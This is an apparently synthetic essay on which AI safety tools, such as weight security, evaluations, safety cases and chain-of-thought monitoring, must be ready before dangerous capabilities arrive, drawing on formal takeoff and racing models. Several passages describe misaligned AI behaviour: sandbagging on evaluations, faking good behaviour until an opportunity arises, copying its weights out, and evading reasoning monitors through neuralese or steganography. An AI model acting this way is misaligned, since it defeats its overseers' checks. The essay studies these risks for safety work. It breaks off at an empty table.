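# Which AI Safety Tools Must Exist Before Which Dangerous Capabilities

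## What it means for a safety tool to be needed before a capability

AI safety research produces methods for measuring, understanding, overseeing and limiting AI systems. Many of these methods are useful whenever they arrive, but some help only if they work by the time AI systems gain a particular dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or carrying out AI research with little human help. A "safety tool" is any such method that someone has shown to work on systems of a stated level of ability. A "dangerous capability" is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm without safeguards. People asked about the order in which other technologies should arrive before they asked which safety tools must precede which AI capabilities.

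### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable, and with something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

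Bostrom's example was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects to atomic precision. He argued that defensive systems should be in place before many independent powers can build offensive ones, because nobody can easily recall a technology that many already hold. He also imagined a laboratory building the first general-purpose assembler before defences were ready, when designs for destructive replicators may already circulate on the internet and a reliable defence looks much harder to build than the weapon. He concluded that states would have to restrict assemblers, by force if persuasion failed, until the countermeasures worked.

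Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recast the proposal as something research funders and regulators could use, with low-emission energy as the model case. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach. Their forum post, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture at a fossil fuel plant, modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, leave it unchanged but reduce the harm it does. Substitute technologies, such as clean energy, deliver similar benefits at lower risk. These examples come from a later chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg, one of the five authors.

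Most of the tools at issue in AI are safety technologies in this sense, since they act on the AI system or on how people run it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity to find out what the model represents and how it reaches its outputs. Overseers can also read the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes to itself before it answers, though that text may mislead them. Anthropic wrote in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (2026) that mistakes it found late in testing put it at risk of overrating this kind of monitoring.

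Reading along is harder with a long-running agent, an AI system that pursues a task through many steps over hours or days with little human input. Developers can combine evidence from all these sources in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given use.

### Four relations behind "must come first"

People who say that a tool must come before a capability may mean any of four things: the tool is a strict prerequisite for the capability, a gate holds the capability back until the tool exists, the tool has a long lead time, or the dependency runs in reverse and the tool depends on the capability. Bostrom's assembler story combines a long lead time with a gate. The defence takes longer to build than the weapon for engineering reasons, and the restriction on assemblers is a rule that governments would have to choose and enforce.

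A tool is a strict prerequisite when nobody can use the capability safely without it. The security of model weights comes closest. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommended in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers prioritize securing weights over building even more powerful models. It argued that a company can withdraw a public service or stop using a model internally, but once the model is trained, its weights can be stolen. How much security is enough depends on who is trying to steal the weights, so even this prerequisite is strict only for a specified attacker.

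A gate is a rule someone sets that forbids anyone from using the capability until the tool exists or a check is complete. Anthropic set one for Mythos Preview, which it expected to be unusually strong. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before opening an early version to wide internal use. OpenAI applied a gate at a later stage, before release. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Several developers have written gates into frontier safety policies, documents that pair levels of capability with the safeguards each level requires. Whoever sets a gate can also change it, and passing a check is evidence only about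 the problems it can detect.

Lead time is a problem when a tool takes longer to build than the warning period will last, because work then has to start before the danger is visible. Bostrom argued that we can't wait for a demonstration of nanotechnology's dangers, because the demonstration might be the end of us. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put in place before those computers can break nearly all current codes.

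Tests of automated AI research are an example of a missed lead time, because stronger models arrived before harder tests did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, scoring so high that the tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Six months later, according to Axios, Anthropic wrote of an internal system it calls Model 2 that it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests still didn't register gains in capability.

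A developer can recover some time by practicing early. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) wrote the kind of argument it expected to need for more capable models and had METR review it. The report covered Claude Opus 4, which had not reached the level at which company policy requires such an argument.

Sometimes people can build or test a safety tool only once the capability exists. Oversight of long-running agents has this problem. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. The review was meant to hold the model back if necessary, but the tool it relied on needed longer experience with that same model. Such a review can block a model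 indefinitely or clear it on weak evidence, and this one cleared the model after a day.

Developers can release a dangerous capability in stages, starting with a few closely monitored users. Anthropic in effect did this with Mythos Preview, which went first to its own staff and then to a small number of partners for cyber defence. The safety tool then has to be ready before wide release, and developers can improve it during the limited release. This is a weaker requirement than having the tool before the model exists, and it leaves the risk of the first stage unaddressed.

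AI companies often argue that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks they are right if the problem is to make one's own system behave. But he also thinks the practice is likely to be destabilising, because it leads to far more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

### When a tool is ahead and when it is behind

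From here on, a safety tool counts as ahead of a capability if it passed a stated test before anyone, including the developer, used systems with that capability, and as behind otherwise. Applying this rule requires knowing what the test was, when the tool passed it, and when systems with the capability were first used. A good result on a weaker model does not count, because the tool might not work on a model that has the capability.

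Whether a safety tool arrives in time can depend on which date is used, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic found that the model could independently discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company published the system card on April 7. If a monitor for catching this kind of hacking had passed its test on March 17, it would have been three weeks early for the announcement but three weeks late for internal use.

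Even the date of outside use can be disputed. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP* points out that launch partners had access weeks before the announcement and that Anthropic's policy doesn't define "public release". Counting from the first use anywhere avoids this dispute.

The better reason to count internal use is that a model can do serious harm without reaching a customer. According to METR, outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company's computers. A safety test held just before public release comes too late for all of these. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

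The strongest systems also appear first in internal use, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues, and some are never released. Axios reported that Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. A rule based on public release would never apply to Model 2. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes developers deploying highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early attempt to examine such use from outside, through a pilot assessment of the agents at work within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

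The rule has two weaknesses. First use can be too late a deadline for tools that prevent theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced them. A tool can also pass its test without being switched on everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A tool may therefore meet the deadline by its test date and still protect nobody in part of a company's operations, and that gap needs to be stated separately.

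### Whether anyone can know the order in advance

All of this assumes that people can tell which technologies reduce risk and which increase it. Nielsen doubts that they reliably can. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that it would make the United States more willing to strike first. Vaccines protect people, but a state can make them part of an attack by withholding them from an enemy. Nielsen found that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, while others call them obviously offensive with equal confidence. Bostrom's 2002 list includes superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, partly because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree.

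Nielsen is tempted to give up on long-range foresight and respond just in time, to problems that are imminent or that people have really strong models of. This worked in one case from his notes, where three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet aircraft, crashed within a year and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. The harm was immediate and visible, and it fell on the customers. Nielsen thinks societies do much worse when harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by third parties. An engineered pandemic would mostly harm third parties, and nobody could count on a series of small ones to learn from. Responding just in time also works only if the safety tool can be ready within the warning period, and a tool with a long lead time won't be.

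Sandberg concedes that anticipating risks is often unreliable, but denies that it is hopeless. He thinks it is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Some dependencies are visible very early. In 1714, for example, Emanuel Swedenborg noted that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Sandberg adds that a protective technology needs only one willing funder, whereas holding back a dangerous one requires everyone to agree. This is an advantage only if the funder is right that the technology is protective, and Nielsen questions that judgement.

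A more modest reply is that nobody needs the complete order. A partial order, which ranks some pairs of items and leaves others unranked, is enough to direct money and staff. One can be confident that weight security should precede a model worth stealing without knowing whether interpretability should mature before agent oversight. It also helps to keep the pairs narrow, since Sandberg expects anticipation to work poorly for general-purpose technologies such as AI. Whether a filter makes it harder to get weapons advice from a model is a much smaller question than whether progress in AI is good.

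Some doubt remains even with narrow pairs. Nielsen is one of many who have argued that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. He asks for regular re-evaluation by independent and diverse judges, which is reasonable for tools of this kind because finishing the tool sooner may also bring the capability sooner.

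## Formal models of the order between safety and capability

A few researchers have modeled how much harm follows if a safety tool arrives after the capability it should precede. None of them has data on the most important quantity, which is how much danger a month of safety research removes. But their models do show which assumptions make the order matter.

### The safety tax and the safety range

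People describe AI safety either as a problem that researchers can solve and then stop spending on, or as a "safety tax", a share of resources that developers must devote to safety for as long as the technology is in use. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) combines these views by letting the tax vary with how capable the technology is. The tax starts low because a weak technology can do little harm, and it ends at a steady level because a mature technology still needs some safety measures. It is usually highest in between, when developers need resources for research into what the measures should be as well as for the measures themselves. The curve can also have several peaks, or none above the final level if researchers finish the safety work early enough.

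In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. He thinks a system about as capable as a person would struggle to build its own power base, run a secret research lab, or steer a leading AI company from inside without the staff noticing. By the time of strong superintelligence, he expects earlier systems to have worked out much of the theory of supervising and aligning stronger ones. Neither protection applies in the period between, which is also when automation of one research field can most easily run far ahead of another. The tax rises if AI automates capability research before safety research, and falls if the reverse happens. He suspects capability research will be automated first because good metrics for it are easier to design.

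Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this, and he has no measurements to support the curve. One commenter, Will Aldred, gave only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be competent at philosophy by default, which casts doubt on the decline after the peak. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about questions whose empirical answers nobody can check yet. Developers could select for that skill on toy problems whose answers they know. This may work, but it assumes that success on toy problems carries over to real ones.

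A developer that pays a high safety tax also has less to spend on competing. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, describes a race in which each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines its standing against rivals.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), uses two positions on a single scale of capability instead of a tax. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer aims to keep the frontier inside the range. It can extend the range through safety progress, track both the frontier and the range through risk evaluation, and stop the frontier from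 moving past the range through capability restraint. In this model, a test for dangerous capabilities improves safety only if someone will hold back or fix the problem when the result is bad.

Carlsmith calls this a toy model. Real capability is not one number, and "safely" means below whatever chance of failure one accepts. Each developer also has its own frontier and its own range, so one developer's caution doesn't stop another from going too far. For questions of timing, the larger gap is that the model omits how fast the range grows and how bad it is to be slightly outside it.

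### Gan's model of a takeoff

The economist Li Gan (2026) assigns rates to both capability and safety in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The time from 0 to 1 is the "takeoff period", which lasts 18 months for a lab at full speed. Such a lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers.

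Capability growth accelerates because the lab's compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. AI also does more of the research over time, so a system at F = 1 works ten times as fast as one at F = 0 on the same compute. F therefore takes about 15 months to reach one half and about three more to reach 1.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge, S, multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). S starts at 0 and grows by 0.086 a month while the lab keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so quadrupling that share makes S grow only 1.5 times as fast. At the 5 percent share, about eight months of safety research halves the danger of each later system, and a year adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been without that research.

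The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the "state hazard", the danger of having a system of capability F. It accrues for as long as the system exists, because the system keeps getting new chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second term is the "step hazard", the danger of building the next system, whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues with each unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the rate at which the lab gains capability. During a pause, the step hazard is zero, but the state hazard of the existing system continues and shrinks only as S grows.

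The total hazard over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is about 75 percent. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months, when capability is highest and rising fastest.

These numbers are inputs to a scenario, not estimates of how dangerous AI is or how productive safety research is. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that a strict regime of outside risk assessment would cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan derived the monthly learning rate of 0.086 from that judgement by treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and solving for the rate that would produce 40 percent. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance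 of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

If the lab halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent of compute, the takeoff lengthens from 18 months to only 22.1. The delay is small because halving the compute cuts research speed by less than a third, and because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. The extra 4.1 months add about 0.35 to S, which makes the final system about 30 percent less dangerous, but the lab also spends longer with each intermediate system.

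### When delay does not help

Whether the protection outweighs the longer exposure is easier to see if one adds up the hazard by level of capability instead of by month:

H = ∫ [h(F)·(dt/dF) + k(F)]·e^(−S) dF, from F = 0 to F = 1

Here dt/dF is the time the lab spends at each level. Slower development increases that time, which raises the state hazard. The step hazard k(F) does not depend on speed, because the lab takes the same steps either way. So slower development can be safer only if S is larger at each level.

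Gan gives a case in which slower development is more dangerous. Suppose every system is equally dangerous to have, building the next one adds no danger, and knowledge depends only on how much time has passed. The hazard in month t is then h·e^(−0.086t), whatever the lab is building. Over a takeoff of T months this adds up to (h/0.086)·(1 − e^(−0.086T)), which rises with T. Slowing down means the lab knows more when it reaches each level, but no level is more dangerous than the one before, so there is no added danger for that knowledge to reduce. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when F reaches 1. If the same hazard continued afterwards, speed would not change the total, so delay still wouldn't help.

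Delay can also fail if the lab learns nothing from safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a cut in capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. With no learning, the cut raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even with no learning, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. That benefit depends on the step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the rush after the pause could add risk, which is the usual worry about a "compute overhang".

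A lab can also learn more about safety without delaying capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that moves compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the beginning, while every capability arrives on its original date. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version with a lower starting risk. In the rules Gan tested, also slowing capability research, with the same limit on lost services, lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

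In this model, the outcome therefore depends on how much people have learned before each level of capability arrives. Delay is one way to give them more time, but it helps only if they use that time to learn.

### How early the learning has to come

A month-long pause for safety research reduces hazard more early in the takeoff than late. Suppose the lab pauses for a month and then continues exactly as before. Gan writes the reduction in hazard as m·A − w, where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from the current system during the pause. At the start of the takeoff, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks as the takeoff goes on, and after month 15.9 a pause increases hazard, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its capability-research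 compute into safety research during the pause, the reduction starts at 0.255 and stays positive until month 16.7.

The model also defines Carlsmith's safety range precisely. At the current S, the range ends at the most capable system whose hazard stays below the highest level people will accept. Gan calculates this for a limit of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. With no safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the limit, so S has to reach at least 4.05, which means halving the hazard nearly six times. Even with every chip used for safety work, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

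If the lab can tolerate finishing a year late, it has 30 months for all its work. Safety research must then be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, no way of arranging the work meets both the limit and the deadline. This illustrates the lead-time problem, in which a lab can already be too late before anything has gone wrong.

The model's main weakness for deciding which tool must come first is that S is a single number. An interpretability result and a better training method both add to the same stock, so a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Real tools are not interchangeable like this. Better monitoring can't make up for stolen weights, for example. Gan reads the catastrophe as a loss of control over misaligned AI, so theft and deliberate misuse are mostly outside the model. The formula also has no strict prerequisites, since a small shortfall in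 S always raises the hazard only slightly.

### Firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), instead models safety as a sharp threshold. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed. The threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of that maximum speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard stays the same or grows with the firm's distance above the threshold.

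Both firms would be perfectly safe if they moved along the threshold at speed g, a strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Whether profit-seeking firms will pace without a regulator depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these two values, the firms may pace or race. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead to a rival that keeps racing.

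Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms lose less growth by staying safe. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If safety moves at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 allows either racing or pacing. If safety moves at nine tenths of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at the same hazard.

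Gan's model of a race between three labs gives a less encouraging result. Making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their speed, but they put more compute into capability research. The model has no risk-free zone for labs to stay in, so less danger only gives each lab less to lose by hurrying. A new safety tool may therefore support restraint, or it may lead labs to speed up and lose part of the safety gain, depending on whether it creates a threshold that firms can recognise and stop at.

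Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide their newest systems for a while before deploying them. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short, because a longer one lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. They assume that a hidden system carries no risk until it is deployed, which is doubtful given METR's warnings about internal use. Their model therefore probably understates the danger of secrecy.

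In their model, the threshold also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a pause always lets safety catch up. Neither more spending on safety nor access to better models makes it catch up sooner. Many people in the field would dispute that better models make no difference.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

*The Checklist*, a 2024 plan by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, presents the opposing view that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier technology. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two reasons for this view. The first is that stronger systems are better to study, because it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will generalise. The second is that stronger systems can do alignment research themselves. If alignment research advances mainly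 in these ways, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and much of the benefit of delay is lost.

The reply is that researchers also need time with each generation of models before the next one arrives. A race shortens each stage of development. The basic argument of Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is that safety work takes time at every stage, and that the amount of time still matters when AI systems do most of the work.

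Gan's equations can represent the cases for and against waiting. To test the case for waiting, Gan lets safety research become three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. He also tries letting knowledge become outdated, so that only half of what researchers learn on the first system still applies to the last. The lab in the model then picks the best month to begin a 12-month pause, during which it moves its capability-research compute to safety.

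| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in catastrophe probability if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
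| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably here only if models improve and early knowledge also fades, in which case it gains about three points. Even then, the best moment comes when capability has covered less than a fifth of its range, so the result does not support building the strongest system first and making it safe afterwards.

Gan chose the threefold increase, however, and that choice matters a great deal. He assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end, but in his baseline it doesn't make safety research any more productive. Someone who expects AI systems to become excellent alignment researchers would reject that baseline assumption, and a large enough increase could move the best date later. This is Cotton-Barratt's question about which kind of research AI automates first, and it can't be answered from the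 equations.

The case against racing is stronger, because access to strong models helps safety researchers little if they have almost no time to use them. At full speed, the lab spends less than three months in total with systems in the upper half of the capability range. At the ordinary rate of learning, research in those months removes about 22 percent of the danger. If research on these stronger systems were three times as productive throughout, it would remove about 53 percent, which is still less than the 64 percent removed by a full year at the ordinary rate.

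But the systems are most dangerous to keep at the end, so the lab has to take that year earlier, while its current system is still fairly safe to have, or reach the end with enough protection already built. This fits the form of restraint Carlsmith prefers. He wants limits that apply again at each new level, with research on real systems allowed throughout, because he doubts that a single pause would solve the problem permanently.

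Delay also does harm that Gan leaves out. Carlsmith uses a death rate of about 0.75 percent a year for people alive now, and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, both of which safe superintelligence might greatly reduce. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He reports that Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 paper that counts only the interests of people alive today, finds at most a few years of delay worthwhile even when the initial risk is very high. For both of them, whether delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly the risk falls during it.

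Nobody has measured that speed, but Gan calculates the value of better evidence about it to a regulator who wants to guarantee both the hazard limit and the one-year deadline. Under Gan's plan for meeting both, customers lose 13 percent of five years of AI services if the regulator can rule out only productivity below 69 percent of the assumed value. The loss falls to 4.1 percent if the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed value.

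## How the argument for safety changes as capability rises

Developers have begun to write safety cases to decide whether a particular system is safe to use, which formal models can't determine. The argument they can make depends on how capable the system is. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument and expect developers to move through them in order as AI gets stronger: inability (the system is unable to cause a catastrophe), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (it would not choose to cause one) and deference (a trustworthy AI vouches for it). Developers need the evidence for each new argument by the time the previous one stops working.

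### Four arguments and when each one fails

Developers make an inability argument when they claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. To test this claim, a red team (people who look for ways to do harm) lists the strategies that a user or the system itself might try. The team then designs safer proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. For a biological weapon, the proxy might be a set of questions about weapons development. Developers then train the system on human demonstrations of the tasks, and the argument holds only if the system still fails them.

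Clymer and colleagues rate evidence of inability as practical and potentially strong, but they don't expect it to last. A system that could automate half the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet. The inability argument can fail sooner if the system does badly on tests on purpose, or if users build software around it that makes it more capable than it was in testing. A developer can watch for such software and withdraw the system in time, but only if nobody has copied the weights. Developers therefore need to secure the weights while the inability argument still holds.

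In 2023 Anthropic committed to certain protections for model weights if its systems became able to survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues restate the reasoning as a condition: AI systems are probably safe if they can't replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and people monitor their actions on the company's servers well enough. A developer can therefore do without weight security and monitoring while its systems can't replicate, but both must already work by the time one can.

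In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would stop the system even if it tried to cause harm. This requires secure weights and a capable red team that fails to get past the safeguards. The argument becomes hard to defend once the system is about as capable as human experts, so the developer needs evidence of trustworthiness by then. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues more generally that inability and control arguments both assume the system's abilities stay below some level, so developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue from trustworthiness.

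A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Developers need evidence of good behaviour across a wide range of tests, and a reason to think that behaviour will continue in deployment. This is difficult because deployment differs from testing and some failures are very rare. Suppose one conversation in a million triggers dangerous behaviour. A developer that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, but it will happen about 100 times in a service that handles 100 million.

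More testing helps with rare failures, but not with a system that recognises tests and behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues suggest showing either that the system is not faking good behaviour or that it internally represents its own actions as harmless. They think both will probably take fundamental research advances. So a check that does not depend on behaviour alone, such as interpretability, has to work before systems can reliably tell a test from real use.

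Human experts will eventually be unable to review AI systems' work reliably. Clymer and colleagues imagine systems that produce thousands of pages of niche technical research a day, which few experts could assess. A deference argument replaces those experts with AI advisers. It requires that the advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and that they consistently give their best judgement. Meeting the second requirement takes a trustworthiness argument about the advisers, which people have to establish while they can still check the advisers' work. If they wait longer, they will be relying on one unchecked AI to judge the safety of another.

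A developer won't necessarily change arguments for every danger at once. The same system may be too weak to help with a biological weapon but strong enough to attack a computer network. The safety case then needs an inability argument for the biological weapon and a different argument for the network attack.

### Schulz's tree for readable reasoning

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments, and none scored top marks on all of practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems. One of the three that did best relies on the system reasoning in text that people can read. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) asks what would have to be true for that argument to work. He thought developers might soon be unable to argue that their systems are safe because they aren't capable of serious harm, and cited the stronger safeguards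 Anthropic had adopted for Claude Opus 4 and the output monitors OpenAI had added to GPT-5.

His proposal extends the inability argument by splitting it in two. The developer shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down, and then monitors what it writes. This requires only that the model can't work through a catastrophic plan without leaving signs of it in the text, so the chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete or honest account of how the model reached its answer. Any route to catastrophe that needs no written reasoning requires a separate safety case.

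Schulz draws the requirements as a dependency tree, in which four nodes matter most. The base node is the assumption that reasoning models remain the leading design. He defines a reasoning model as one that works in language, can compute for longer before answering, and leaves some record of that computation. He doesn't take the assumption for granted, because chatbots without this kind of reasoning led the field for only about two years, from November 2022 to December 2024. Still, it has held up well enough for companies to rely on it. Stanford AI Lab dates the first production use of chain-of-thought monitoring to 2026, and such monitoring is useful only if the models reason in text.

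The next node is the claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't reason in writing. One technical reason to expect this of current models is that a transformer, the design behind them, can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence for each piece of text it produces. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Developers can test the claim by running their usual tests for dangerous capabilities without letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The tests will overestimate what the model can do silently if it reasons inside its answer, and underestimate it if they don't bring out its full ability.

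Later work has weakened this node. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought. This "time horizon", expressed as the time a skilled person would take to do the task, has doubled roughly every year. At that pace, models would be able to complete tasks sixteen times as long in four years. Time horizons with a chain of thought double every few months, so models still gain a great deal from written reasoning. But the safety case needs the horizon without a chain of thought to stay below the length of the shortest dangerous task, no matter how much longer the other horizon is.

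The evidence on whether the reasoning will stay readable is mixed. Schulz lists several pressures against it, including that developers rarely reward readability in training and save money when models reason in fewer words. Some researchers are also building models that pass internal numbers instead of words from step to step, known as "neuralese". Schulz knew of only small demonstrations of this in October 2025. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* names two designs from 2026 that reason outside ordinary text.

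Forum writers disagree about whether incentives will keep AI reasoning readable. *The unintelligibility is ours* compares the odd wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to personal shorthand that drifted because nothing kept it humanlike, and predicts that companies will move away from it as long as plain English is more efficient. *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* includes the opposite prediction for neuralese, that every AI company will adopt it if it brings meaningfully better capabilities. Both could be right, since both expect developers to choose whatever works best.

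In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief calls this kind of monitoring fragile because developers could easily lose it through later design choices, and recommends that they publish standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. The tree does include a fallback, a separate model that translates unreadable reasoning into plain text, but Schulz leaves open how to tell a faithful translation from a merely plausible one.

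The last node is the claim that the monitor catches what matters. Schulz wants tests in which the model gets help to evade the monitor and still fails. For a monitor that runs during wide use, that help has to include anything the model might come across in its work, including published research on evasion. In experiments he cites, enough training against a monitor let models evade it completely. Nobody yet knows how to compare that training with the pressure on a model in ordinary training. A model might also fail the evasion test on purpose, which he says could be a critical weakness in the whole case.

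Production use supports this node only in part, because it shows that companies can run such monitors at scale but not how much the monitors miss. The Frontier Model Forum treats these monitors as one layer of defence among several, partly because very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

### What the prediction markets add

Schulz opened markets on two of the nodes, the leading design and readability, at Manifold, a site where people bet play money. One is on when no leading system will be a reasoning model. Another, *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, has a companion market on when all such models will ("SOTA" means state of the art). The other markets are on reasoning that is still in text but that people can't use. They cover "linguistic drift" (text in a language only the model can read), "steganography" (relevant steps hidden in ordinary-looking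 text), and "alien reasoning" (concepts that human experts can't follow).

| Event | By January 2027 | By January 2030 | Source and date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
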